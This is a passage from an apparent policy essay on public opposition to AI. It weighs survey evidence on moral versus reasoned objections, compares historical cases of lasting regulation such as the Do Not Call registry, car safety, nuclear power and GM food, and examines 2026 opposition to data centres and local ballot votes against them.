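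Better AI would probably win over people in the middle but not committed opponents. If so, total opposition would shrink, and what remained would be more principled. How much this matters in politics depends on whether the people in the middle ever acted on their doubts.

The example also leaves out two other differences between the projects. They asked about different uses of AI, automating a clerk's job and making friends with a machine, and they described different improvements. Friis and Riley described AI that was cheaper and more skilled than a clerk, but such AI may not be safe, so people who think safety is the problem had no reason to change their answer.

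### Whether moral opposition is unreasoned

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues say that many opponents have moral objections to AI, and suggest that the moral reaction comes before the arguments. Inzlicht puts this most strongly, saying that when someone offers three reasons for opposing AI and each fails under mild scrutiny, "You're watching someone feel." If that's right, asking people why they oppose AI tells us little about what would end their opposition, and neither safer nor better products would reduce it much.

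The psychologists' main statistical support is that attitudes to the different uses of AI fit a single latent factor, as though one underlying attitude produced all of the answers. People who object to AI art tend to object to AI lawyers and AI companions too. If people weighed the risks and benefits of each use separately, we would expect their answers to correlate less strongly.

A shared factor doesn't show that the attitude is moral or that it came before the reasons. Distrust of technology companies, or a belief that AI will put many people out of work, would also make people's answers correlate. The surveys behind the factor measured attitudes at one time, so they can't show whether the attitude or the reasons came first.

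*Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable 589 Americans found 100 uses of AI: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability. Each contributed to the prediction. This is compatible with the single factor, which explains why some people are more hostile to AI than others, rather than why some uses are less popular. But it is hard to call opposition mere feeling when it varies so predictably with risk and benefit. Better AI would affect only part of this opposition, since a more capable machine is no less unnatural and may be better at deceiving people.

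Interviews show a similar pattern. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI and why. One academic used it to find the key points for a lecture but would not let it write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer was happy to use AI to extend an existing promotional image but not to make a whole poster. Downes and colleagues think people decide by rules of thumb, which is compatible with Inzlicht's view that they don't calculate. But the interviewees accepted AI for some tasks and not others, and could say why, which doesn't look like a blanket reaction to the word "AI".

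Knowing more about AI art also seems to increase opposition to it, which we would not expect if the opposition came from a lack of reasoning. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that people find the ethical problems of AI art harder to accept once they understand how it is made. The background to the article is an early 2025 auction at Christie's in New York, where AI-generated works sold for more than $700,000 and over 6,000 artists protested that developers had trained the models on copyrighted images without permission.

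The psychologists' question misses the complaint of those protesters. AI art could be perfectly safe and greatly benefit the public while the artists remained unpaid. An artist could honestly say that her view would not change even if AI art were safe and beneficial, yet a licence fee might change it. By the counterfactual test, she is objecting to a harm to herself, but a survey that asks only about safety and benefit in general would record her as an absolutist.

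Some opponents may also have rejected the premise that AI could be "proved safe", because people who don't trust the companies or the government may find it impossible to imagine anyone proving it. Others may say "never" and mean "not for a long time". The share of Americans telling Pew that they would never trust AI with important decisions fell between 2024 and 2025, so some people gave up that answer in less than a year. This reading fits the strongest opponents less well, though, because their scores still predicted what they did in the 573-day follow-up.

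Refusing to change one's mind for a benefit can also be reasonable. Most people would not betray a friend for any amount of money, and they don't think this makes them irrational. In the comments on his newsletter, Speak Now Regret Later, Inzlicht accepts that some fixed rules are necessary but warns that a rule immune to evidence can't be corrected when it is wrong. His example is the moral condemnation of homosexuality by majorities in many populations. One reader suggests instead that people turn to moral language because commentators reduce any milder concern to a lesser issue, as they did with the Pope's remarks on AI.

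Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) returns to the question in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, agreeing that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable and asking whether it is. No survey can answer that, because it is a question for moral philosophy. Inzlicht is not a neutral judge of it, since he has argued publicly that AI is normal technology and that alarm about it rests on fear, but his evidence doesn't depend on his opinions.

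*Against Frictionless AI*, by Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, gives opponents a good argument: AI may take away the effort that makes thinking, writing and friendship worthwhile. The podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* (Decoding the Gurus, 2026) introduces this idea as the possibility that AI "works too well". Someone who opposes AI for this reason would tell the psychologists that no improvement would change her mind. She would be right, because each improvement removes more of the effort she values, and she would have reached that view by thinking about consequences.

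The moralization study is therefore good evidence that better or safer products would not easily change many opponents' minds. It is much weaker evidence that these opponents have no reasons for their view, and those it classes as immovable probably include some people who want a remedy that nobody mentioned.

### Three years of better AI

AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2026. Programmers who had used ChatGPT to draft a few lines of code could now hand whole projects to tools like Claude Code. Yet the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both years.

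In the simplest version of the disappointment explanation, most opposition comes from disappointment, people noticed that AI got better, and no other source of opposition grew. The trend shows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one.

The earlier jump in concern is also hard to blame on bad products. Concern rose 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, when only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT. Disappointment from using ChatGPT could explain the whole rise only if it had made nearly four in five users newly concerned. People may have been disappointed by other products or put off by what they heard, but a large part of the public seems to have become worried about AI when it first impressed them.

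After 2023, disappointment could have fallen while fear rose, leaving total concern unchanged. Suppose that of the 52 people in every 100 who were concerned in 2023, 26 were disappointed and 26 were afraid. If better products then reassured ten of the disappointed people while ten people who had been relaxed became afraid, the total in 2026 would still be 52.

There is decent evidence that fear grew. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose in both the Pew and Quinnipiac polls. Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI* (2026) reports that in Gallup's survey, the share of workers who thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in 2026. The 2026 figure was 23% among people whose employers had adopted AI, so working alongside AI doesn't seem to reassure people, although employers may adopt it first in the jobs most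 exposed to it.

One experiment suggests that news of AI's success can itself produce resistance. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch a video about AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated topic. Managers who learned about displacement cut back their plans to adopt AI, even though managers normally gain from automation and the video didn't show AI working badly. If the public reacts similarly, each impressive demonstration could win some people over and frighten others.

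There is less evidence that disappointment fell. If fear had been replacing disappointment, we would expect doubts about accuracy to shrink, but Quinnipiac's respondents distrusted AI's information about as much in March 2026 as they had a year earlier. That comparison covers just one year, and a person can distrust a chatbot's facts while finding it more useful than before.

Perhaps disappointment didn't fall because people hadn't used the better AI or didn't trust it. According to Gartner, customers' use of company chatbots hadn't measurably changed since 2022. People who have seen a machine make mistakes also tend to abandon it, even when it is the better choice.

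Better AI may not reduce opposition if people don't believe it will be accurate about them. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, by Purcell and Bonnefon, is about software that rates a person's moral character. People were less willing to accept a rating when they expected the software to misjudge them. They also underestimated how many others shared their moral outlook, and thought AI would be less accurate about unusual people like themselves. This looks like disappointment, since an accurate score would answer the complaint, but better software may not help because each person expects to be the exception. PsyPost's *People believe their moral traits are too distinct for AI to judge* (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that there may be little appetite for such ratings "even when the technology gets more accurate". The study used abstract scenarios rather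 than real decisions such as hiring, so the reluctance might weaken where an accurate score would help somebody get a job.

If disappointment drives opposition, opposition could stay level for years while AI improves, because companies' promises can grow too. A chatbot that would have amazed people in 2022 can still disappoint them in 2026 if its makers now talk about curing diseases. On this account, opposition would fall only if companies delivered more or promised less. The label penalty suggests that part of the dislike may have nothing to do with quality.

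The flat line in Pew's results could also hide changes in either direction, because Pew asks only which feeling is stronger. A person whose mild unease turned to dread between 2023 and 2026 would give the same answer in both years. So would someone who came to like her chatbot but was still slightly more worried than hopeful.

Better AI might even lower opposition by reassuring people who mistakenly assume that a smarter machine must be a kinder one. Myers and Everett explain that trust in a machine depends on whether it works and on whether it is honest and well intentioned. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), they discuss the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an intelligent system could have more or less any goal, so greater intelligence alone doesn't make a machine safer. They note that more capable models today do tend to fit human moral judgements better, but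 they attribute this mostly to companies training them to behave. If companies skipped that training, people who expect smarter machines to be kinder would still be reassured by progress, and would fear powerful AI less even though it was just as dangerous.

Repeating Friis and Riley's survey would be a better test than the Pew trend. Their participants said which jobs they would automate with the AI of 2025, and which they would automate if AI did the work better than people for less money. AI already meets that second condition in some jobs. If people meant what they said, support for automating those jobs should already have risen towards the level they gave for the better AI. If it hasn't, either people haven't noticed the improvement or they don't want in practice what they agreed to in the survey. There is some reason to expect a gap between wishes and behaviour. *Future of Work with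 AI Agents* compares workers' stated wishes with records of how people used the Claude chatbot in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use, although some of these occupations may be small, or a chatbot may have been little help in them at the time.

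## Which kinds of public complaint have produced lasting regulation

If better AI wins over the doubters but not the committed opponents, the political effect depends on which group had been influencing legislators and whether the resulting laws last. AI laws are too new to show this, so older technologies that annoyed, endangered or offended people offer better evidence.

Counting laws isn't enough, because a law can pass and then come to nothing. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what becomes of reforms, told the Niskanen Center that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted". Regulation is *durable* if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

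1. Did it take effect? The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, tried to limit bonuses that reward bankers for taking risks. As the law professor John Coffee reports (Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*), regulators drafted elaborate rules and adopted none of them.
2. Does anybody enforce it?
3. Has it survived attempts to delay, weaken or repeal it? If nobody has ever attacked a law, its survival shows little.
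4. Does it still change what people or companies do? The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 stopped commercial banks from underwriting securities. Congress repealed that ban only in 1999, but the Federal Reserve had loosened much of it during the 1980s.

### Leaving and complaining

Albert Hirschman introduced exit and voice in a 1970 book, and his two ideas support an argument that danger produces more regulation than disappointment:

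1. A disappointed customer can leave at little cost.
2. Customers who can leave usually go quietly and don't ask for a law.
3. People in danger often can't leave, because the harm reaches them whether or not they buy the product.
4. People who can't leave complain, and eventually take their complaint to politicians.
5. Laws that start this way last.

Hirschman (1980), in an article that returns to the subject of his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, predicts that customers will leave a company whose food tastes worse but will speak up about a health hazard. By the same reasoning, buyers would avoid an ugly car but protest about an unsafe one.

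Complaining takes time and effort, and most people would rather let somebody else do it. But Hirschman argues that when the public interest is at stake, some people find taking part rewarding in itself, even if they are free to leave. His examples include the wave of protest in 1970 after American troops invaded Cambodia, and the behavior of universities as shareholders. Shareholders who dislike a company's management normally sell, but when the issue was pollution or racial discrimination, universities tended to keep their shares and press for change. On this account, a person who could delete ChatGPT in a minute might still campaign against it because she is worried about what it does to other people.

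The argument's weakest claim is that disappointed customers can leave. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) compared tweets to the major American airlines with the airlines' punctuality. Passengers complained more when flights ran late, especially where one airline ran a larger share of the flights and they had fewer alternatives. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) also found considerable support for Hirschman's theory in complaints about local telephone service. A late flight is a disappointment, so disappointed people do speak up when they are stuck. However, the passengers were complaining to the airline, which is far from getting a law passed.

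Leaving can also fail to fix anything. Hirschman describes customers who switch between equally bad suppliers, so each company gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and never learns that anybody is unhappy. Someone who changes banks to escape a chatbot may well find another one at the next bank.

People can sometimes avoid a danger on their own. A smoker can quit, and a careful driver can buy a safer car, though she still shares the road with everyone else's. People who feel trapped don't reliably turn to politics. Hirschman suggests that much apparent apathy is really interest combined with the hope that someone else will act. That might describe some of the voters who told pollsters that AI could end humanity but left it off their list of top issues.

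Hirschman later weakened the contrast himself. In *Shifting Involvements* (1982), he argued that people who expected too much from buying things become disappointed and turn to public life for a larger purpose. The New York Review of Books gives the example of the 1960s protest movements, which followed a decade of enthusiasm for consumption. But *Shifting Values*, an essay on his work, points out that people disappointed by politics also go back to private life. If that's right, disappointment can start a campaign but may not keep people involved long enough to defend the law it wins.

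Hirschman offers little support for the last step of the argument, that laws passed in response to danger last. That step requires a theory of what happens after the public stops paying attention.

### When the public loses interest

Anthony Downs described the usual pattern in a 1972 essay that *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints at length. For years, only experts worry about a problem. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which becomes confident that the government can solve the problem. People gradually learn what a solution would require, including from themselves, and they get discouraged or bored as another issue takes over. The problem then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

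Downs thought that problems that go through this cycle generally have three features, at least to some degree. They hurt a minority much more than everyone else, they come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they aren't exciting, or no longer are. Many harms from AI have the first two features. For example, victims of deepfakes are few compared with the half of American adults who use chatbots.

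He was more hopeful about institutions. Agencies and programmes that governments create at the peak of attention "almost always persist", he wrote, and often have some effect after the public has moved on. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of this by counting the 2,071 times the US government created, replaced or closed one of its organisations between 1933 and mid-1982. In five policy areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

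The decades compared are uneven, though. The "1930s" cover less than seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve, which inflates the later figures. Transport reorganisations were rarer after the 1960s peak than before it, at about 1.8 a year against 2.2. Welfare reorganisations roughly doubled, from one a year to two, and the yearly rate also rose in the other three areas. A reorganisation can weaken an agency as well as strengthen it, so these counts are evidence that governments stay involved, but not that they stay strict.

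Disasters often cause the public alarm that leads to regulation. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), calls them *focusing events*, meaning sudden, harmful events that the public and officials learn about at roughly the same time. The standard example is the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Bills on liability for oil spills had been stuck in Congress since the 1970s, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the tanker ran aground. Birkland found that a disaster has the most effect when organised groups are ready to use it to push for a bill.

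Coffee (2012) is more pessimistic about what comes next. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* argues that financial crises produce a *regulatory sine curve*, in which an angry public gets strict laws and the industry then wears them down. The decline begins with hesitant implementation, followed by timid enforcement and then changes to the law itself. Coffee takes his explanation from the economist Mancur Olson. A small group with a lot at stake, such as the large banks, can organise and pay lobbyists for years, but the public organises only in a crisis because each person has only a little at stake.

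The speed of the decline varies. Coffee says the American laws that followed the crash of 1929 stood largely untouched for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank lasted a few years at most before it was weakened. He suggests that the 1929 crash had more vivid villains and that they matched the reforms better. After 2008 the danger was *systemic risk*, the chance that one bank's failure would bring down others, and few voters had strong feelings about how large a bank must be to need closer supervision. Congress set that threshold at $50 billion and later raised it to $250 billion. This is a problem for the simple argument that danger produces lasting regulation. The harm was enormous and nobody could avoid it, but the protection against it eroded quickly because the public couldn't see how it worked.

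*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues the opposite, that laws passed after crises are often badly designed and very hard to repeal, so each crisis adds more regulation. The two views conflict less than they appear to. Repealing an American law requires agreement between both houses of Congress and the president, so the text tends to stay, but a regulator can loosen the detailed rules much more easily. A law loosened this way remains in force but no longer changes conduct.

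In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik compares reforms in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing, and argues that the ones that last break up the old alliance of interests around a policy. In his review, *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) notes that these reforms were meant for the general public and had no powerful groups behind them. Kelman led the purchasing reforms himself, so he isn't a detached reviewer.

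A law can also create its own defenders, which political scientists call *positive feedback*. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident in the 1960s that pensioners would mobilise to protect Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and they did. A 1988 Medicare reform made pensioners start paying at once for benefits they would get later. They protested and Congress repealed it, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Both laws addressed the fear of illness in old age, so that fear can't explain why only one lasted.

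In the Watson Institute's *Healthy change* (2016), Patashnik predicted that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, would not be repealed outright but could be eroded, because it treated people differently and had not yet built a loyal constituency. Less than a year later, a repeal attempt failed in the Senate by one vote.

### Unwanted telephone calls

Telemarketing calls interrupted dinner, but few people thought the calls endangered them, and a better sales pitch would not have helped. By the counterfactual test, the complaint was about imposition, since it would end if people could refuse the calls. In practice they couldn't, even after Congress passed a telemarketing law in 1991. Regulators required each company to keep its own list of people who had asked it not to call, so a household had to refuse one company at a time.

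In June 2003 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, opened a national Do Not Call registry. People registered ten million numbers in the first four days. In September a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that the commission lacked the authority to run it. Two days later the House of Representatives voted 412 to 8, and the Senate 95 to 0, to give the commission that authority. On the same day a judge in Denver ruled that the registry violated free speech, but an appeals court let it go ahead in October and upheld it the following February. Congress made registrations permanent in 2008, and by 2024 the list had more than 250 million numbers.

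The registry has done less well on enforcement. The commission has sued more than 150 companies and people, and mainstream companies mostly obey the rule. But internet calling made it cheap for fraudsters to dial millions of numbers from abroad with false caller IDs, and complaints passed seven million in the 2017 fiscal year. People now complain most about callers who ignore the law.

The do-not-call registry lasted even though hardly anyone was afraid of telemarketing. One reason is that it gave people a way to stop the calls, which the market had not done, and everyone who signed up would lose that protection if the registry were abolished. It also had few powerful opponents, because political campaigns, charities, pollsters and companies with existing customers could go on calling. Politicians helped draft these exemptions, which left telemarketing firms without their most useful allies.

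### Cars

Driving was far more dangerous than answering the telephone. About 51,000 people died on American roads in 1966, or 5.5 for every 100 million miles travelled. Few people gave up their cars as a result. The usual view, which suited the manufacturers, was that bad drivers caused crashes.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked that view in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which argued that manufacturers knowingly sold dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his personal life, and its president apologised to a Senate committee in March 1966. The company had become the sort of vivid villain that Coffee thinks helps a law last. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act passed both houses without a vote against it and became law that September.

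The first standards applied to cars built from January 1968, and required seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. The law also made manufacturers notify owners of safety defects. In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the change. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags. By 2024 the death rate had fallen to about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, partly because of better roads, better trauma care and less drunk driving.

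Insurers mattered as much as public fear in the campaign for car safety. Olson's theory predicts that a diffuse public will lose to an organised industry, but this public had the insurance industry on its side. Insurers remained concerned with airbags long after Nader had left the front pages.

One safety rule did fail quickly. The government required most 1974 models to have an interlock that prevented the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement by the end of 1974. The interlock would have saved lives, but it irritated drivers every day, while a crash was a remote possibility. Annoyance overturned this part of the law even though fear of danger had produced the law as a whole.

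Hirschman's theory fits the history of the car law, but the law isn't an independent test of it. According to Public Books' *Listen Closely*, Nader and the consumer movement influenced his 1970 book.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, melted part of a reactor's core. It killed nobody, and the average extra radiation dose to people in the area was tiny. About 140,000 people nevertheless left their homes, roughly as many as cars were killing in the US every three years, and regulators stopped issuing licences for about a year.

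In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether a person takes the risk voluntarily and whether it could kill many people at once. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. *Dread* combines lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and a split between those who benefit and those who bear the risk. *Unknown risk* covers harms that are new, invisible, delayed or poorly understood by science. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted it regulated.

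Nuclear power scored very high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, and both groups put nuclear power first. Experts put it 20th and motor vehicles first. The samples were small, but the pattern explains why Three Mile Island mattered so much. Slovic argued that people learn little from a train crash, but take a small failure in a dreaded, unfamiliar system as a sign that the people in charge don't understand it.

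The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to binding rules. From 1980, a new reactor could not run at full power without an approved plan for protecting people within about ten miles. On Long Island, Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that the area around the nearly finished Shoreham plant could not be evacuated safely, and it refused to take part in planning. Federal regulators later allowed power companies to write the plan themselves when local officials refused, and they licensed Shoreham in 1989. By then its owner had agreed to hand the plant to the state for closure. The plant had cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

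The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gets too much credit for ending American nuclear construction. Orders for new reactors had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. California had banned new plants in 1976. Public fear probably reinforced a decline that had begun for economic reasons.

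Dread of nuclear power may also be wearing off. Emergency planning rules are still in force, but Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia have repealed their restrictions on new reactors since 2016. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner plans to restart, to match the power its data centres use. People get used to a technology over time, and they may accept more risk when they want what it provides.

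### Genetically modified food in Europe

Shipments of genetically modified (GM) soya from the United States reached Europe in late 1996. Earlier that year the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, after years of saying that beef was safe. Although no one could show that the soya had hurt anybody, European governments approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and by 2004 they had strict laws on approval, tracing and labelling.

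Slovic's dimensions explain part of this. Genetic engineering was new, its possible harms were invisible and delayed, and shoppers could not tell which products contained it. It scored high on unfamiliarity in his studies. But the dimensions describe perceived risk, and much of the European objection was moral. *Europe Ambivalent on Biotechnology* (Gaskell et al., 1997) found that people would accept some risk from an application they considered useful, but that moral doubts acted as a veto however useful or risky they thought it was. The German opponents who would ban GM plants regardless of benefit or risk held a stronger version of the same view.

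Since 2015, European law has let governments act on objections of this kind. They can ban the growing of an approved GM crop on grounds such as land use or farm policy, without evidence that the crop is dangerous. Seventeen countries, and regions of two others, used this power within months.

The rules have also survived a serious legal challenge. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and its judges ruled in 2006 that Europe had unduly delayed approvals. Approvals resumed, but the European Union kept its system. Coffee argues that Europe has been slow to roll back financial rules because no single election can change the European Commission's attitudes, and lobbyists who win over one national leader still have to win over the others. The same explanation probably applies here.

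Europe still grows very little GM food, almost all of it maize in Spain and Portugal. But Europe accepts GM crops where avoiding them would be expensive. Its farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soya every year, and shops don't have to label the resulting meat, milk and eggs. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules, so the regulation is now partly weakening, roughly a quarter of a century after its peak.

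Principled objection to GM food was common in the United States too, but it did not produce strong rules there. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) found that 64% of Americans they surveyed opposed GM food, and that 71% of those opponents would ban it whatever the risks and benefits. Activists also had a focusing event in 2000, when Larry Bohlen of Friends of the Earth sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found maize that regulators had approved only for animals. The manufacturer recalled the shells, but Congress passed no general law on GM food. It did not require disclosure until 2016, and companies may provide it as a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Nisbet (2006) treats the low level of controversy in the United States as a puzzle that researchers had yet to solve.

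### What four cases cannot prove

| | Telephone calls | Cars | Nuclear power | GM food in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | Imposition | Danger | Danger, with dread | Principled objection, with some fear |
| Took effect | 2003 | 1968 | 1980 | 2002–2004 |
| Enforced | Against legal callers, rarely against fraudsters | Yes, mainly through recalls | Yes | Yes |
| Survived attacks | Yes, two court rulings | Mostly; lost the interlock | Federal rules yes; several state bans no | Mostly; gene-edited plants are leaving the system |
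| Still changes conduct | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes for growing, much less for animal feed |
| Organised defenders | Few, but 250 million registered numbers | Insurers, safety groups | Environmental groups, some local governments | Environmental groups, organic farmers |

All four complaints produced rules that have lasted at least two decades, so the table provides no evidence that danger works better than annoyance or principle. It also can't show that the three work equally well, because it includes only complaints that led to well-known laws and omits those that led to nothing or to forgotten laws. A fair test would start from a list of complaints and follow all of them, which nobody has done for the categories in the counterfactual test.

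Lasting regulation may also be less unusual than it seems. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, describe American policy as long stretches of stability with occasional sudden change. If most laws stay in place for decades whatever caused them, we can learn little about the original complaint from a law's survival.

The strength of the opposing industry is a serious rival explanation. *Dodd-Frank*, a paper from the University of Sheffield, concludes that Congress was able to create a consumer protection agency for finance in 2010 because disagreements among financial companies made their opposition ineffective. Telemarketers were a small industry without allies, and car makers faced opposition from insurers. European farmers had barely started to plant GM crops, whereas about half of America's soya was already GM by 2000. In each case, the same public feelings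 could have led to a different result if industry opposition had been stronger.

Agencies also help regulation last. Once the government had set up an office for car safety, it employed engineers to write standards whether or not voters were thinking about crashes that year. This fits Downs's view of institutions, and the same would be true of an office created in response to annoyance. An agency's strength depends on its leaders and budget, though. In February 2025, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to stop most of its work.

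None of the four is a clear case of disappointment, and for AI this is the most important gap. The best candidate elsewhere is the American lemon law, which makes a manufacturer replace or refund a new car it has repeatedly failed to repair. Connecticut passed the first in 1982, every state now has some version, and the laws have lasted. Some of the faults they cover are dangerous, but a buyer can also use them for a car that simply doesn't work.

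Lemon laws suggest that whether people can leave matters more than whether they feel cheated or afraid. Nobody needed a law about bad restaurants, apart from food safety rules, because a dissatisfied diner can eat somewhere else. The owner of a defective new car has already spent the money. A chatbot subscriber who is tired of wrong answers is more like the diner, because she can cancel this month. Someone whose insurer will only discuss a rejected claim through a chatbot is more like the car owner, and a right to reach a human being would help her roughly as the Do Not Call registry helped people who were getting telemarketing calls during dinner.

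## The laws and votes that opposition to AI has produced so far

Opposition to AI has a much shorter record than opposition to cars or nuclear power, but the complaints are easier to compare because several reached American politicians at about the same time and most concerned the same industry. Sorting the results by complaint shows which complaints produced rules and which of those rules have already failed to last. The four durability checks used for the older cases also apply here.

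### Why people oppose data centres

A Quinnipiac University poll found in March 2026 that 65% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their community. Pollsters offered opponents three possible reasons, none of them AI itself, and 72% of them chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* describes a better test. In March, 71% of Americans opposed a local data centre, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant. In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, about a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI. By the counterfactual test, most of this opposition is about the local harms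 of running AI.

Cole (2026) argues in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* that the opposition has causes other than the facilities themselves. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked 809 adults how they would feel about a facility within ten miles of their home, randomly assigning each person a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. Data centres were less welcome than nuclear plants. Of the four, people expected data centres to bring the fewest local benefits and thought their developers were the most likely to break promises or hurt the community. The institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people asked about data centres "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large".

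The experiment is good evidence that people distrust developers, but weaker evidence of what they think of AI. Participants tended to judge data centres by what they would do for the local economy, and Cole links the distrust of developers to the missing jobs. To show that AI is the problem, the institute would need to describe identical buildings and vary only what the computers were for. However, about two thirds of respondents in the October Ipsos poll opposed new data centres anywhere in the United States, ABC News reports, so people object to more than having one nearby.

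### What a higher bill does to support

In January 2026 the polling firm Public First asked 2,093 adults online, for Politico, about a data centre within three miles of their home. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that 37% would support it and 28% would oppose it, with most of the rest neutral. The poll then asked about a rise in electricity bills. The $5 and $50 figures below come from *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026). The other two are estimates, calculated by applying Plautz and Marshall's percentages to the 37% who initially supported the data centre.

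| Rise in the monthly bill | Support among all adults |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| $5 | 23% |
| $10 | about 19% |
| $25 | about 14% |
| $50 | 12% |

Support for the project drops 14 points if it adds $5 to people's bills, and only 11 more if it adds $50. Many supporters seem to think a data centre shouldn't raise their bill at all. But the question mostly shows what would drive supporters away, and gives little evidence of what would win opponents over.

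Survey answers suggest that many opponents of data centres would bargain. In June 2026 the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who didn't support a local data centre how large a one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% of them, or about 18% of everyone surveyed, said it would take more than $1 million. Some of this group may object on principle, and others may resent what sounds like a bribe.

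*Data Center National Polling* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, found that 58% of voters would let a data centre project go ahead if it disclosed its electricity use, paid for the power infrastructure it needed and went through public review. Only 23% preferred a moratorium on all new data centres to "clear rules", although the poll described those rules in flattering terms. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) similarly reports that support for statewide moratoria weakened when companies promised to cover the related electricity costs and limit environmental damage.

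Complaints about electricity prices may also reflect wider concerns. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Whether people thought a data centre would make their community a better place to live mattered nearly three times as much to their support as anything else the survey measured, including electricity prices.

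Opposition had grown by July, when Public First repeated its question and found 41% opposed and 24% in favour, according to BTW Media. The increase was 20 points among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 7 points among Trump voters.

### The November votes

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted in 10 states on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that opponents won all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Over half of the measures were in Ohio. Other counts differ a little, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at 13.

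These towns were not a random sample. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) notes that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, and people seldom collect signatures for a vote they expect to lose. Still, 77% of voters in these contests sided against data centres, almost the same as the 76% in NBC's exit poll who said they would oppose one in their own community.

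Voters also punished politicians over data centres. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion site, recalled their mayor and two commissioners. Earlier in the year, four council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats for supporting a $6 billion project, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who promoted his state in 2025 as a world centre for AI, stopped new permits in September 2026 but still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, power and air. Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters this year were also angry about prices and the Trump administration.

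### How well data centre rules are holding

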